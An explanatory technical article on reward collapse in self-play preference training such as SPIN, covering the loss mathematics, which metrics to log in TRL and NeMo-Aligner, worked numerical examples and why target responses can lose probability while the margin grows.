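# Reward collapse in self-play preference training: why target responses lose probability, how to detect it and how to prevent it

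## How self-play preference training works

Self-play preference training fine-tunes a large language model on a dataset of prompts and good responses. The model writes its own response to each prompt, and training then raises the probability of the dataset's response relative to the model's own. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced the method for language models under the name SPIN. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) later proposed a modified version of the same name, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) proposed another, called T-SPIN.

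The target response, y, is the dataset's response, and the generated response, y', is the model's own. A round is one cycle of generating and training, which the papers call an iteration and number from 0. SPIN's loss depends only on a gap between the two responses, and that gap can widen while both become less probable. The model then moves away from the responses it was supposed to learn, a failure called reward collapse. Its exact definition uses a few quantities from ordinary fine-tuning.

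### The probability of a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the beginning of a response, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response of m tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

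$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. To generate a response, software samples a token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats. It can also score an existing response by running the model over the text and reading off the probability of each token, without sampling. A trainer can therefore find the probability of any response, including one that the model would almost never write.

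The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which is extremely small for a response of hundreds of tokens, so practitioners work with the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-likelihood −2.3. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has log-likelihood −139. Longer responses thus tend to have lower log-likelihoods whatever their quality. Perplexity corrects for length. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is 2 for the 200-token response. Log-likelihoods are measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, and a fall of 10 nats makes a response about 22,000 times less likely.

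### Supervised fine-tuning

The plain way to teach a model from target responses is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the targets:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each step of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the target's tokens, given the target's earlier tokens. Up to a constant, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the distribution of the targets, p_data, to the model's distribution. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and reaches zero only when they match, so the ideal outcome of SFT is a model that reproduces p_data exactly. The divergence grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to something in the dataset, so SFT tends to produce a model that gives some probability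 to everything in the targets. Zeng and colleagues call this mode covering.

The SFT loss depends only on the log-likelihood of the target response. If that log-likelihood falls, the loss rises by the same amount and the next training steps counteract the drop, a correction that isn't built into preference training.

SFT eventually stops improving a model, which is the reason to go beyond it. Chen and colleagues took a model that had already been through SFT and found that further SFT on the same data left its benchmark scores flat or even lowered them, although its responses were still visibly worse than the targets. In one of their examples, a prompt about commuting in Southampton, the target response acknowledges a lack of current data, while the SFT model's response gives precise and probably invented percentages for cars, public transport and bicycles. SPIN uses the remaining difference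 between the model's responses and the targets as its training signal.

### Direct preference optimization

Preference training trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to human comparisons. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that doesn't use a separate reward model.

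Their argument begins with the penalised objective: expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. (They write β for λ.) The best possible model under that objective has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The quantity Z(x) is a normalising constant, a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it in practice. It depends only on the prompt, however. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Subtracting one reward from the other removes Z(x). What remains of each reward is the first term, λ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and under the reference model. This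 is the implicit reward. The DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Each training step pushes the log-likelihood of y_w up and that of y_l down with equal weight. This weight is close to λ when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

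The loss does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable. The push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one act on the same parameters, and the loss depends only on their net effect on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues state in a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. For example, if the implicit rewards of both responses in a pair fall by 5, the loss on that pair does not change.

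### SPIN step by step

DPO needs someone to judge which response is better. SPIN replaces the judge with an assumption, namely that the target in the dataset is better than whatever the model currently writes. The algorithm takes a dataset of N prompts with their targets, a starting model with parameters θ₀ and a number of rounds T. In round t it goes through these steps:

1. Sample one response y' to each prompt from the current model, with parameters θ_t.
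2. Form the pair (y, y') for each prompt, with the target as the preferred response.
3. Train the model to minimise the loss below over all pairs, keeping a frozen copy of the θ_t model as the reference. The result is θ_{t+1}.
4. Copy θ_{t+1} into the opponent's role, so that the new model generates the next round's responses and serves as the next reference.

The loss applies a decreasing convex function ℓ to the margin:

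$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-z}\big)$$

With this logistic ℓ, the formula is the DPO loss, with y as the preferred response and y' as the dispreferred one. The SPACE paper by Wang and colleagues gives SPIN's loss as a difference of two separate losses, one for each response, which is a different function from the original form above.

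Each round of training starts from the reference model, so at the first step both implicit rewards and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2 (about 0.693) whatever the data. The reference changes each round, and the zero point of the rewards changes with it. A target reward of −1 at the end of round 2 therefore measures only the probability lost since the start of round 2.

### The game behind the loss

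Chen and colleagues derive the implicit reward differently from DPO, without a model of human preference. They describe training as a game between two versions of one language model. The main player is a scoring function f(x, y), which should give high values to target responses from the dataset and low values to responses from the model. The opponent is the model from the previous round, which should generate responses that the scoring function cannot distinguish from targets.

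In its simplest form, the main player's task is to maximise the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y'), which is equivalent to minimising a linear loss, ℓ(z) = −z. Chen and colleagues warn against this loss because it has no lower bound, so continued training would drive the score of generated responses towards minus infinity. They chose the logistic loss because it never goes below zero and flattens as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, its slope is below 0.007 in magnitude. This slows the growth of the scores but does not stop it, since a wider margin always lowers the logistic loss a little further. The logistic loss also sets no lower limit on the target's score. Their convergence theorem, which states that training settles only when the model matches the data, also covers a linear loss, so the reason for choosing the logistic loss is practical stability, not the theorem.

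Once the main player has a scoring function f_{t+1}, the opponent looks for a distribution p that scores well under it without moving far from the old model:

$$\max_{p}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

To solve this, define a new distribution by reweighting the old model and normalising:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

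Writing out the KL divergence shows that the opponent's objective equals −λ KL(p ‖ p̂) + λ log Z(x). The second term does not depend on p, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p̂, so the best opponent is p̂.

A language model with parameters θ may not be able to represent p̂ for an arbitrary scoring function. Chen and colleagues get round this by restricting the scoring functions to those that already have the form of a log-ratio between two language models:

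$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

If f_{t+1} has this form with parameters θ_{t+1}, then substituting it into the formula for p̂ cancels the old model and leaves the model with parameters θ_{t+1}. The network trained to separate targets from generated responses is therefore also the best opponent for the next round, so step 4 of the algorithm only copies it, without further training, and one loss trains both players. The coefficient λ still sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger λ keeps the new model closer to the previous one.

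### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same set. They refer to human-annotated data, but they also note that OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's dialogues. The targets were therefore machine-written, so "target" describes them better than "human response".

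Round 0 used 50,000 pairs. In rounds 1 to 3, the team combined 50,000 new pairs with the 50,000 generated for the previous round, so half of the generated responses came from an older model than the algorithm prescribes. Each round consisted of two epochs (passes through the pairs). The average score on a standard set of six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over the four rounds.

λ (written as β in the experimental settings) was 0.1 for most of the training. The team raised it to 5.0 in the last round, in keeping with their advice that a larger λ makes training more stable as the model approaches the data. This increase changes the scale of the reward curves. If a target loses 10 nats of log-likelihood, its implicit reward is −1 with λ at 0.1 and −50 with λ at 5.0. Dividing the reward by λ makes the rounds comparable.

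The code that Chen and colleagues released stores each pair under the labels "real" and "generated", and it generates all of a round's responses before training starts. It trains for three epochs by default, while the paper used two. The datasets first uploaded were wrong, and the team replaced them in April 2024. The public copy of the starting model has also changed since the experiments, so repeating them faithfully requires the older revision. Wang and colleagues ran SPACE with the same number of prompts on eight H100 processors. For each round, they needed about 50 minutes to generate the responses and 3.2 hours to train on them.

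### Fixed targets and judged samples

In SPIN, SPACE and T-SPIN, the preferred response comes from a dataset and stays the same in every round. In other methods that are also called self-play, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge ranks them, and the top-ranked response becomes the preferred one. The judge may be a reward model, a rule or the language model itself.

A program's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind it is. The training library verl offers a recipe called SPIN, but the method described in verl's *Recipe* (2025) is the judged kind. The current model produces several responses to each prompt, and a function labels one as chosen and one as rejected. In the worked example, the function applies a rule to answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The trainer applies the DPO loss to that pair and can refresh the reference model from the current one at set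 intervals. *Recipe* presents the difference from the original SPIN as a deliberate extension. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits what the model can learn. When a judge picks the better of several samples, the target can change during training.

A fall in probability means different things depending on whether the preferred response comes from a fixed dataset or from judged samples. With a fixed dataset, a trainer can measure the log-likelihood of the same response at every checkpoint of every round, and a steady decline shows that the model is moving away from text it was meant to reproduce. With judged samples, the model has just written the preferred responses, and each batch brings different ones. Their average log-likelihood may fall because they have grown longer or more varied. Even when a particular preferred response loses probability, the model may have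 shifted towards a better one. It is worth checking in the code where the preferred response comes from before diagnosing reward collapse.

### What reward collapse means

Reward collapse in self-play preference training is a sustained fall in the implicit reward of target responses while the margin stays steady or grows. A brief dip that reverses does not qualify. If the margin also shrinks, training is failing to meet its objective, and the cause is different.

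An invented example with λ = 0.1 shows why the loss alone is not enough to detect the problem. At the start of a round, the target response has a log-likelihood of −100 and the generated response has one of −60. Two training runs from this starting point end as follows.

| | Target log-likelihood | Generated log-likelihood | Target reward | Generated reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
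| Start of round | −100 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Healthy run | −90 | −80 | +1 | −2 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Collapsing run | −110 | −100 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 0.049 |

The two runs have the same margin and loss, but the target has become about 22,000 times more likely in the healthy run and about 22,000 times less likely in the collapsing run. The table also shows that, as Wang and colleagues point out in the T-SPIN paper, a model can give the target a higher implicit reward than the other response and still be more likely to write the other response. This happens in both runs because the reward measures the change in log-likelihood since the start of the round, whereas generation depends on the log-likelihood itself.

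Averaged over the dataset, the implicit reward of the targets equals λ times the drop in SFT loss since the start of the round. If this average is negative, as in reward collapse, the SFT loss has risen and the KL divergence from the data to the model has grown by the same amount. A collapsing run therefore moves the model further from p_data by the measure that SFT minimises, even though the stated aim of SPIN is to match p_data.

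The same phenomenon has other names. Wang and colleagues observed it for human-annotated responses in SPIN's first round and call it "reward decline." In ordinary preference training, the usual term is likelihood displacement, from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which documents cases where the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning. *ECHO* (2026) describes a related but more extreme failure called vocabulary collapse. A Llama-2-7B model trained to rank lists of options for a driving agent ranked the correct option first on 99.5% of unseen lists. But within 504 training steps, 89% of the probability that training had freed went to a single obscure token, and almost every response the model generated ended up repeating it.

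The phrase "reward collapse" also has an older use, for reward models whose scores take on the same distribution whatever the prompt. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning in which length penalties shorten a model's reasoning until its accuracy drops. Some writers also use it for failures of reinforcement-learning self-play. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) call this "training collapse" in *Survive or Collapse* and study it in systems that set and solve their own problems. These are all different problems, with different causes and remedies.

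## Tracking the reward and likelihood of target responses

A collapsing run and a healthy one can finish with the same loss, so a trainer has to track the reward and likelihood of target responses separately from the margin. This adds almost no computation, because the SPIN loss already requires the log-likelihoods of both responses under the current model and the reference model. The training code only has to record these four numbers before subtracting them.

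### What to log

The four log-likelihoods give the target reward, the generated reward, the margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin, which most training libraries call accuracy. The raw log-likelihoods are also worth keeping, because a reward measures only the change in log-likelihood since the start of the round. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens in its response makes responses of different lengths easier to compare.

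A few large changes can dominate the average target reward. An average of −0.5 may mean that every target lost a little probability, or that the reward fell to −5 for a tenth of the targets and did not change for the rest. The share of targets with a negative reward distinguishes these cases.

The same figures are needed for held-out targets, which the model has not trained on. The SPIN code from Chen and colleagues allows for this by writing a test file alongside the training file. However, their starting model had already undergone SFT on the dataset that supplied SPIN's training prompts. The held-out targets may therefore have started with unusually high likelihoods, and part of any later fall could be the model forgetting memorised responses. Using targets that appeared in neither SFT nor SPIN training avoids this problem.

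A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first round, set aside a few hundred prompts whose targets no stage of training has used. Score the targets with the initial model and store each one's log-likelihood and token count.
2. At the start of each round, generate responses to the held-out prompts as well as the training prompts, with the same sampling settings.
3. During the round, log the rewards, margin, accuracy and log-likelihoods on the training batches and, at regular intervals, on the held-out pairs.
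4. At the end of the round, score the held-out targets again and compare the results with the start of the round and with the initial model.
5. Save a set of the new model's responses to the held-out prompts for the tests on sampled output described below.

The size of the held-out set limits how small a decline a trainer can detect. If the change in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 20 nats across targets, the average over 400 targets has a standard error of 1 nat. An average fall of 8 nats is then clear, but a fall of 1 nat could be noise.

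### Names in the training libraries

TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, records most of these quantities by default in both training and evaluation. NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo-Aligner has its own SPIN trainer and lists fewer. The names in the SPIN column below come from logs that users have published, and match the "real" and "generated" fields in Chen and colleagues' data format. The other names below come from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* and NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*.

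| Quantity | SPIN logs | TRL | NeMo-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reward | Rewards/real | rewards/chosen | rewards_actual_mean |
| Generated reward | Rewards/generated | rewards/rejected | rewards_generated_mean |
| Margin | Rewards/margins | rewards/margins | Difference between the two means |
| Share of pairs with positive margin | Rewards/accuracies | rewards/accuracies | acc |
| Target log-likelihood | Logps/real | logps/chosen | SFT loss on validation data, with the sign reversed |
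| Generated log-likelihood | Logps/generated | logps/rejected | – |

Hugging Face describes logps/chosen as the average log-probability of the preferred response's tokens. That could mean each response's total log-probability, averaged over the batch, or an average per token. The logged values are totals if the change in reward between two checkpoints equals λ times the change in logps/chosen.

TRL also logs the entropy of the model's token predictions and `mean_token_accuracy`, the proportion of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the target. Both are useful supplements, but the logits columns are not, because logits are unnormalised scores and adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

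NVIDIA advises users to check that the target reward rises above the generated reward. It says a larger difference is better and treats the absolute values as less important, but a collapsing run passes this test. NeMo-Aligner's validation metric gives a better warning. To save generation time, the toolkit computes only the SFT loss on validation targets. If that loss rises while acc improves, held-out targets are losing probability.

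### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.1. At the start of a round, a 200-token target response has a log-likelihood of −120, and a 100-token generated response has a log-likelihood of −90. After training, these fall to −128 and −110.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{target reward} &= 0.1\times(-128+120) = -0.8\\
\text{generated reward} &= 0.1\times(-110+90) = -2.0\\
\text{margin} &= -0.8-(-2.0) = 1.2\\
\text{loss} &= \log(1+e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.263
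\end{aligned}
$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.263, and the pair counts as correct in the accuracy metric. But the target response's log-probability has fallen by 8 nats, making the response about 3,000 times less likely than before, and it is still less likely than the generated response.

The difference between the two log-likelihoods at any point in a round equals the difference at the start plus the margin divided by λ:

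$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)=\log p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)+\frac{\text{margin}}{\lambda}$$

Here that is −30 + 12 = −18. The target would become more likely than the generated response only at a margin above 3.0, where the loss is below 0.05 and the training signal is about a tenth of its initial strength.

The drop in the target's likelihood is easy to miss on a per-token plot. The target's average log-probability falls from −0.60 to −0.64 nats per token, which raises its perplexity only from 1.82 to 1.90. The generated response's average falls from −0.90 to −1.10. The target is more probable than the generated response per token throughout, although it is less probable as a whole.

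### Adding up the rounds

After each round, the trained weights become the new reference, so the next round in the example starts with a target log-likelihood of −128 and a target reward of zero. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes the same reference update in NVIDIA's toolkit. TRL does the same when a user starts each round as a new job without specifying a reference, because the trainer then uses the model from the start of that job as the reference.

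Two more rounds of the invented example show the effect:

| Round | Target log-likelihood at start | At end | Target reward at end | Total change since initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −120 | −128 | −0.8 | −8 nats |
| 1 | −128 | −133 | −0.5 | −13 nats |
| 2 | −133 | −136 | −0.3 | −16 nats |

Someone looking at the three reward curves separately might conclude that the problem was fading, since each round ends with a higher reward than the last. In fact the target has become about nine million times less likely than it was under the initial model. The total change after T rounds is

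$$\log p_{\theta_T}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\lambda_t}$$

where r_t is the target's reward at the end of round t and λ_t is the coefficient in that round. Each reward divided by its λ is the log-likelihood at the end of a round minus that at the start, so the intermediate values cancel. The division has to come before the sum, because λ may differ between rounds, as it did in Chen and colleagues' training.

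The sum is exact only if every round uses the same targets, each reward comes from the round's final checkpoint rather than a running average over training batches, and that checkpoint becomes the next reference. If the software refreshes the reference in the middle of a run, as verl's recipe can, the reward's zero point shifts within a single curve. Scoring the held-out targets against stored results from the initial model avoids these complications.

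### Measurements on SPIN

In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues plotted the target and generated rewards during SPIN's first round. Both fell, but the generated reward fell faster, so the margin grew. Wang and colleagues interpret the falling target reward as a gradual loss of the ability to generate high-quality responses. The curves alone do not establish this, because a model can become less likely to write particular targets and still answer benchmark questions as well as before, or better. In the paper's benchmark results, SPIN's average score rose in round 0, from 48.42 to 48.51 for Mistral-7B and from 44.88 to 46.69 for Zephyr-7B.

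Logs from three training runs show the size of the decline. AmberYifan published two of them, *spin-margin1* and *zephyr-spin-nll*. The run in *spin-margin1* used SPIN and started from the Zephyr SFT model. The third, *phi3-spin-phi3-data*, is a similar log for Microsoft's Phi-3-small. In all three, the ratio between changes in reward and changes in log-likelihood implies that λ was 0.1 and that the logged log-likelihoods are totals, so we can calculate how far the targets moved from their starting point. All figures are for evaluation data.

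| Run and step | Target reward | Generated reward | Margin | Loss | Change in target log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spin-margin1, step 100 | +0.88 | −8.94 | 9.83 | 0.0103 | +8.8 nats |
| spin-margin1, step 700 | −2.43 | −23.37 | 20.94 | 0.0052 | −24.3 nats |
| phi3-spin-phi3-data, step 1500 | −20.43 | −59.79 | 39.35 | 0.0000 | −204.3 nats |
| zephyr-spin-nll, step 1500 | +3.13 | −10.79 | 13.93 | 0.1067 | +31.3 nats |

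In spin-margin1, the target responses first gained probability and then fell below where they started, while the margin doubled. In the Phi-3 run, the most extreme case, the loss rounds to zero and the margin is the largest of the three, but the average target lost 204 nats of log-probability, about 150 of them by the first evaluation at step 500. Accuracy was 100% in every evaluation of every run, so it could not have been used to detect these drops.

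The zephyr-spin-nll run followed the healthy pattern. "NLL" usually stands for negative log-likelihood, which suggests that the loss included an SFT term, though AmberYifan does not describe the loss. The run is not a controlled comparison with spin-margin1. Both logs list the same starting model, but the average log-probability of the target responses started at −134.7 nats in one and −128.2 in the other, so either the evaluation data or the starting weights must have differed.

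In the T-SPIN paper, Wang and colleagues found that in round 1 of SPIN on Zephyr-7B, nearly half of the training samples had targets with higher rewards but lower log-likelihoods than the generated responses. On average, targets were more likely than generated responses in round 0 and less likely in rounds 1 and 2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference model in SPIN's reward, which lets the reward and the log-likelihood rank responses differently. Because the pairs stay fixed during a round, the formula from the worked example implies that a positive average margin means the targets have become more likely relative to the generated responses since the round began. If targets were still less likely than generated responses during round 1 despite their higher rewards, they must have been even less likely by comparison at the start of the round, just after the updated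 model had written new responses. The reversal between rounds therefore comes from the switch to new generated responses and does not by itself show that the targets lost probability.

The spin-margin1 log shows the opposite combination. Before training, the average log-likelihood was −94 nats for the generated responses and −128 for the targets. By the end, the targets were 176 nats more likely than the generated responses, but 24 nats less likely than at the start. Detecting such a drop requires comparing the targets' likelihood with its earlier values, not only with that of the generated responses.

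### Reading the curves

The table below lists common patterns. The reward columns describe averages within one round, and each interpretation applies only if the pattern lasts beyond the first few evaluations.

| Target reward | Generated reward | Other signs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Margin grows | Healthy training |
| Rises | Rises more slowly | Margin grows | The model is learning features that both responses share; healthy for the target |
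| Stays near zero | Falls | Margin grows | Training only suppresses generated responses, and the SFT loss does not improve |
| Falls | Falls faster | Margin grows, accuracy is high | Reward collapse |
| Rises briefly, then falls | Falls throughout | Margin grows | Reward collapse that an early check would miss |
| Rises on training targets, falls on held-out ones | Falls | Training and held-out curves separate | Memorisation of the training targets |
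| Ends each round slightly below zero | Falls | Total change grows from round to round | Slow collapse that the resets conceal |
| Falls | Falls more slowly, or rises | Margin is negative, loss exceeds 0.693 | Training is failing at its own objective; check for swapped labels or too high a learning rate |
| Stays near zero | Stays near zero | Loss stays near 0.693 | The pairs are nearly identical, or the learning rate is too low |

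The brief rise followed by a fall also occurs outside self-play. When *ACPO* (2026) trained vision-language models with DPO, the preferred response's reward rose early on and then declined markedly after step 1000, while the dispreferred response's reward also fell. Checking only the first few hundred steps would have missed the decline.

A trainer may also want to plot the gradient norm, which is the overall size of each parameter update before the learning rate scales it. TRL records it as grad_norm. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) introduces SPIF, a variant of SPIN, and compares the gradient norms of the two methods. A sudden jump in the norm at the step where the target reward starts to fall suggests that the optimisation is unstable, while a steady norm makes a gradual cause more likely.

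### Length, memorisation and the missing probability

A fall of 0.04 nats per token lowers the total log-probability of a 200-token target by 8 nats and that of a 1,000-token target by 40, so long responses dominate an average of totals. A long target can also have a lower total than a short generated response and still be more probable per token. The T-SPIN paper's count of mismatched samples uses whole responses, so differences in length may account for some of them. Per-token figures correct for length but make large drops in total probability look small. It is best to plot both, and to use the total when calculating how much less likely a target has become.

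Some losses also change what the logged reward means. SimPO, a preference-training method that Wang and colleagues adapted to self-play for comparison, divides each log-likelihood by the response's length. Neither SimPO nor T-SPIN has a reference model, so their reward curves do not start from zero and the formula for adding up rounds does not apply.

Memorisation can hide a decline on training targets. A run of four rounds with two epochs each trains on every target at least eight times, so the model may learn the exact wording of those responses while becoming less likely to write similar ones. Scoring held-out targets can reveal this, and scoring variants of a target also helps. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did the latter for ordinary preference training. It scored the preferred and dispreferred responses, unrelated responses,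 and versions of the preferred response edited with synonyms, paraphrases or different punctuation. If a target loses probability but its paraphrases gain some, the model may have kept the content and changed the wording, which is less worrying than a fall in both.

The likelihoods of chosen responses don't show where lost probability went, even when every one is recorded. A language model's probabilities over all possible responses add up to one, so any probability that the target and generated responses lose overall must go to other responses, which nobody has scored. Those may be harmless rewordings or something much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an example from research on likelihood displacement, in which the prompt asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-it initially refused, but DPO training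 could make it comply by shifting probability away from refusals. The falling likelihood of the preferred response would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the model had begun to comply.

### Tests on sampled output

A trainer has to sample from the model to find out which responses gained the probability that the targets lost. The trainer should use the same held-out prompts and sampling settings in every round, and compare the samples with both the targets and the initial model's responses.

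Response length is the quickest thing to check. The median token count shows whether responses are getting longer or shorter relative to the targets, and the share of responses that reach the generation limit shows how often the model fails to stop. A change in length does not prove collapse, because training may be correcting responses that were initially too short or too long.

Repetition within a response can be measured as the share of its four-token sequences that have already occurred in it. The share of all output made up of the single most frequent token would catch the kind of vocabulary collapse that *ECHO* reported. Both measures need the initial model as a baseline because repetition may predate self-play. In a T-SPIN case study, the prompt asked for a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped in a crisis. The initial model produced ten questions. Seven asked about the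 organisation's impact on someone or something, and the last repeated an earlier question word for word. After the first round of T-SPIN, the response thanked three charities in nearly identical paragraphs, and by the third round it was an ordinary letter. A repetition score would have shown this improvement, but only reading the text would have shown that the initial model's response did not answer the request at all.

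Overall drift from the initial model is also easy to estimate. The trainer scores the current model's samples under both models and averages the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p_\theta(y'_i\mid x_i)-\log p_{\theta_0}(y'_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

A large drift value means that the model now writes text its predecessor would rarely have written. Successful training should also produce large drift, so the value is informative only alongside the change in target likelihood. If drift is large and target likelihood is falling, the model has changed a lot, but not toward the target responses.

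The most direct test is to train a separate classifier to tell targets from samples. Wang and colleagues prove in the SPACE paper how the best possible classifier behaves. With equal numbers of both kinds of response, it gives a response y the probability σ(r*) of being a target, where

$$r^*(x,y)=\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and p_θ is the model that wrote the samples. If the model matched the data exactly, r* would be zero everywhere and the classifier would be right half the time. The average of r* over targets is the KL divergence from the data to the model, the quantity that SFT minimises. A good classifier's average log-odds on held-out targets are therefore a rough estimate of how far the model still is from the data. If self-play is working, this estimate should fall from round to round.

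Each round needs a new classifier, trained on one set of prompts and tested on another. A control classifier given only the length of each response shows how much of the result comes from length alone. A second control, trained to separate two random halves of the targets, should score about 50%, and a higher score means there is a leak in the setup.

Accuracy near 50% on the real task may mean that the model has come close to the data, or only that the classifier is weak. Accuracy near 100% in every round hides any change between rounds. This is a realistic risk, because in spin-margin1 the model being trained could already separate every evaluation pair after 100 steps, or 3,200 training pairs. A smaller classifier, or one trained on fewer examples, makes differences between rounds easier to see.

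## Why the target's probability can fall while the margin grows

The SPIN loss depends only on the margin, so it stays the same if the log-likelihoods of the target and the generated response fall by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't correct a shared fall. Such a fall can start because both log-likelihoods depend on the same parameters, so a gradient step that reduces the loss by lowering the generated response's log-likelihood can also lower the target's.

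### One gradient step on one pair

Let g be the gradient of the target's log-likelihood, which lists how much that log-likelihood changes per unit change in each parameter. Let g' be the gradient for the generated response. One step of plain gradient descent on a single pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta w\,(g-g'),\qquad w=\lambda\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$$

where η is the learning rate and w is a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. For a small step, the change in a response's log-likelihood is the dot product of its gradient with Δθ:

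$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)&\approx\eta w\,\big(|g|^2-g\cdot g'\big)\\
\Delta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)&\approx\eta w\,\big(g\cdot g'-|g'|^2\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ηw|g − g'|², which is positive whenever g and g' differ, so the step widens the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The target's log-likelihood still falls if g·g' is greater than |g|².

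This can happen in a model with only two parameters. If g = (1, 0), g' = (2, 1) and ηw = 1, then |g|² = 1, g·g' = 2 and |g'|² = 5, so the target's log-likelihood changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the generated response's by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap, which is the margin before multiplication by λ, still grows by 2. The target depends only on the first parameter, and the generated response depends on it twice as strongly. The update lowers this parameter, which reduces the generated response's log-likelihood more than the target's.

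The dot product g·g' can't exceed |g| times |g'|, so the target can fall only if g' is longer than g and the two point in broadly similar directions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived this condition for DPO and a more general one for other margin-based losses. The change in each response's probability depends on the other's gradient, which they call "gradient entanglement". When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO on a dataset of summaries, the log-likelihoods of both responses fell, and they report that the dispreferred response often had the larger gradient.

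They also tested where the overlap comes from by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The preferred response gave the correct label and the dispreferred one gave the opposite label. With one-word responses ("Positive" against "Negative"), the preferred response gained probability. It lost some with "Positive sentiment" and more with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while the gradients for the words both responses shared were strongly aligned. The theory assumes that the model gives the shared words a higher probability after the correct label than after the wrong one. Lowering their probability in the dispreferred response then has a larger effect than raising it in the preferred one.

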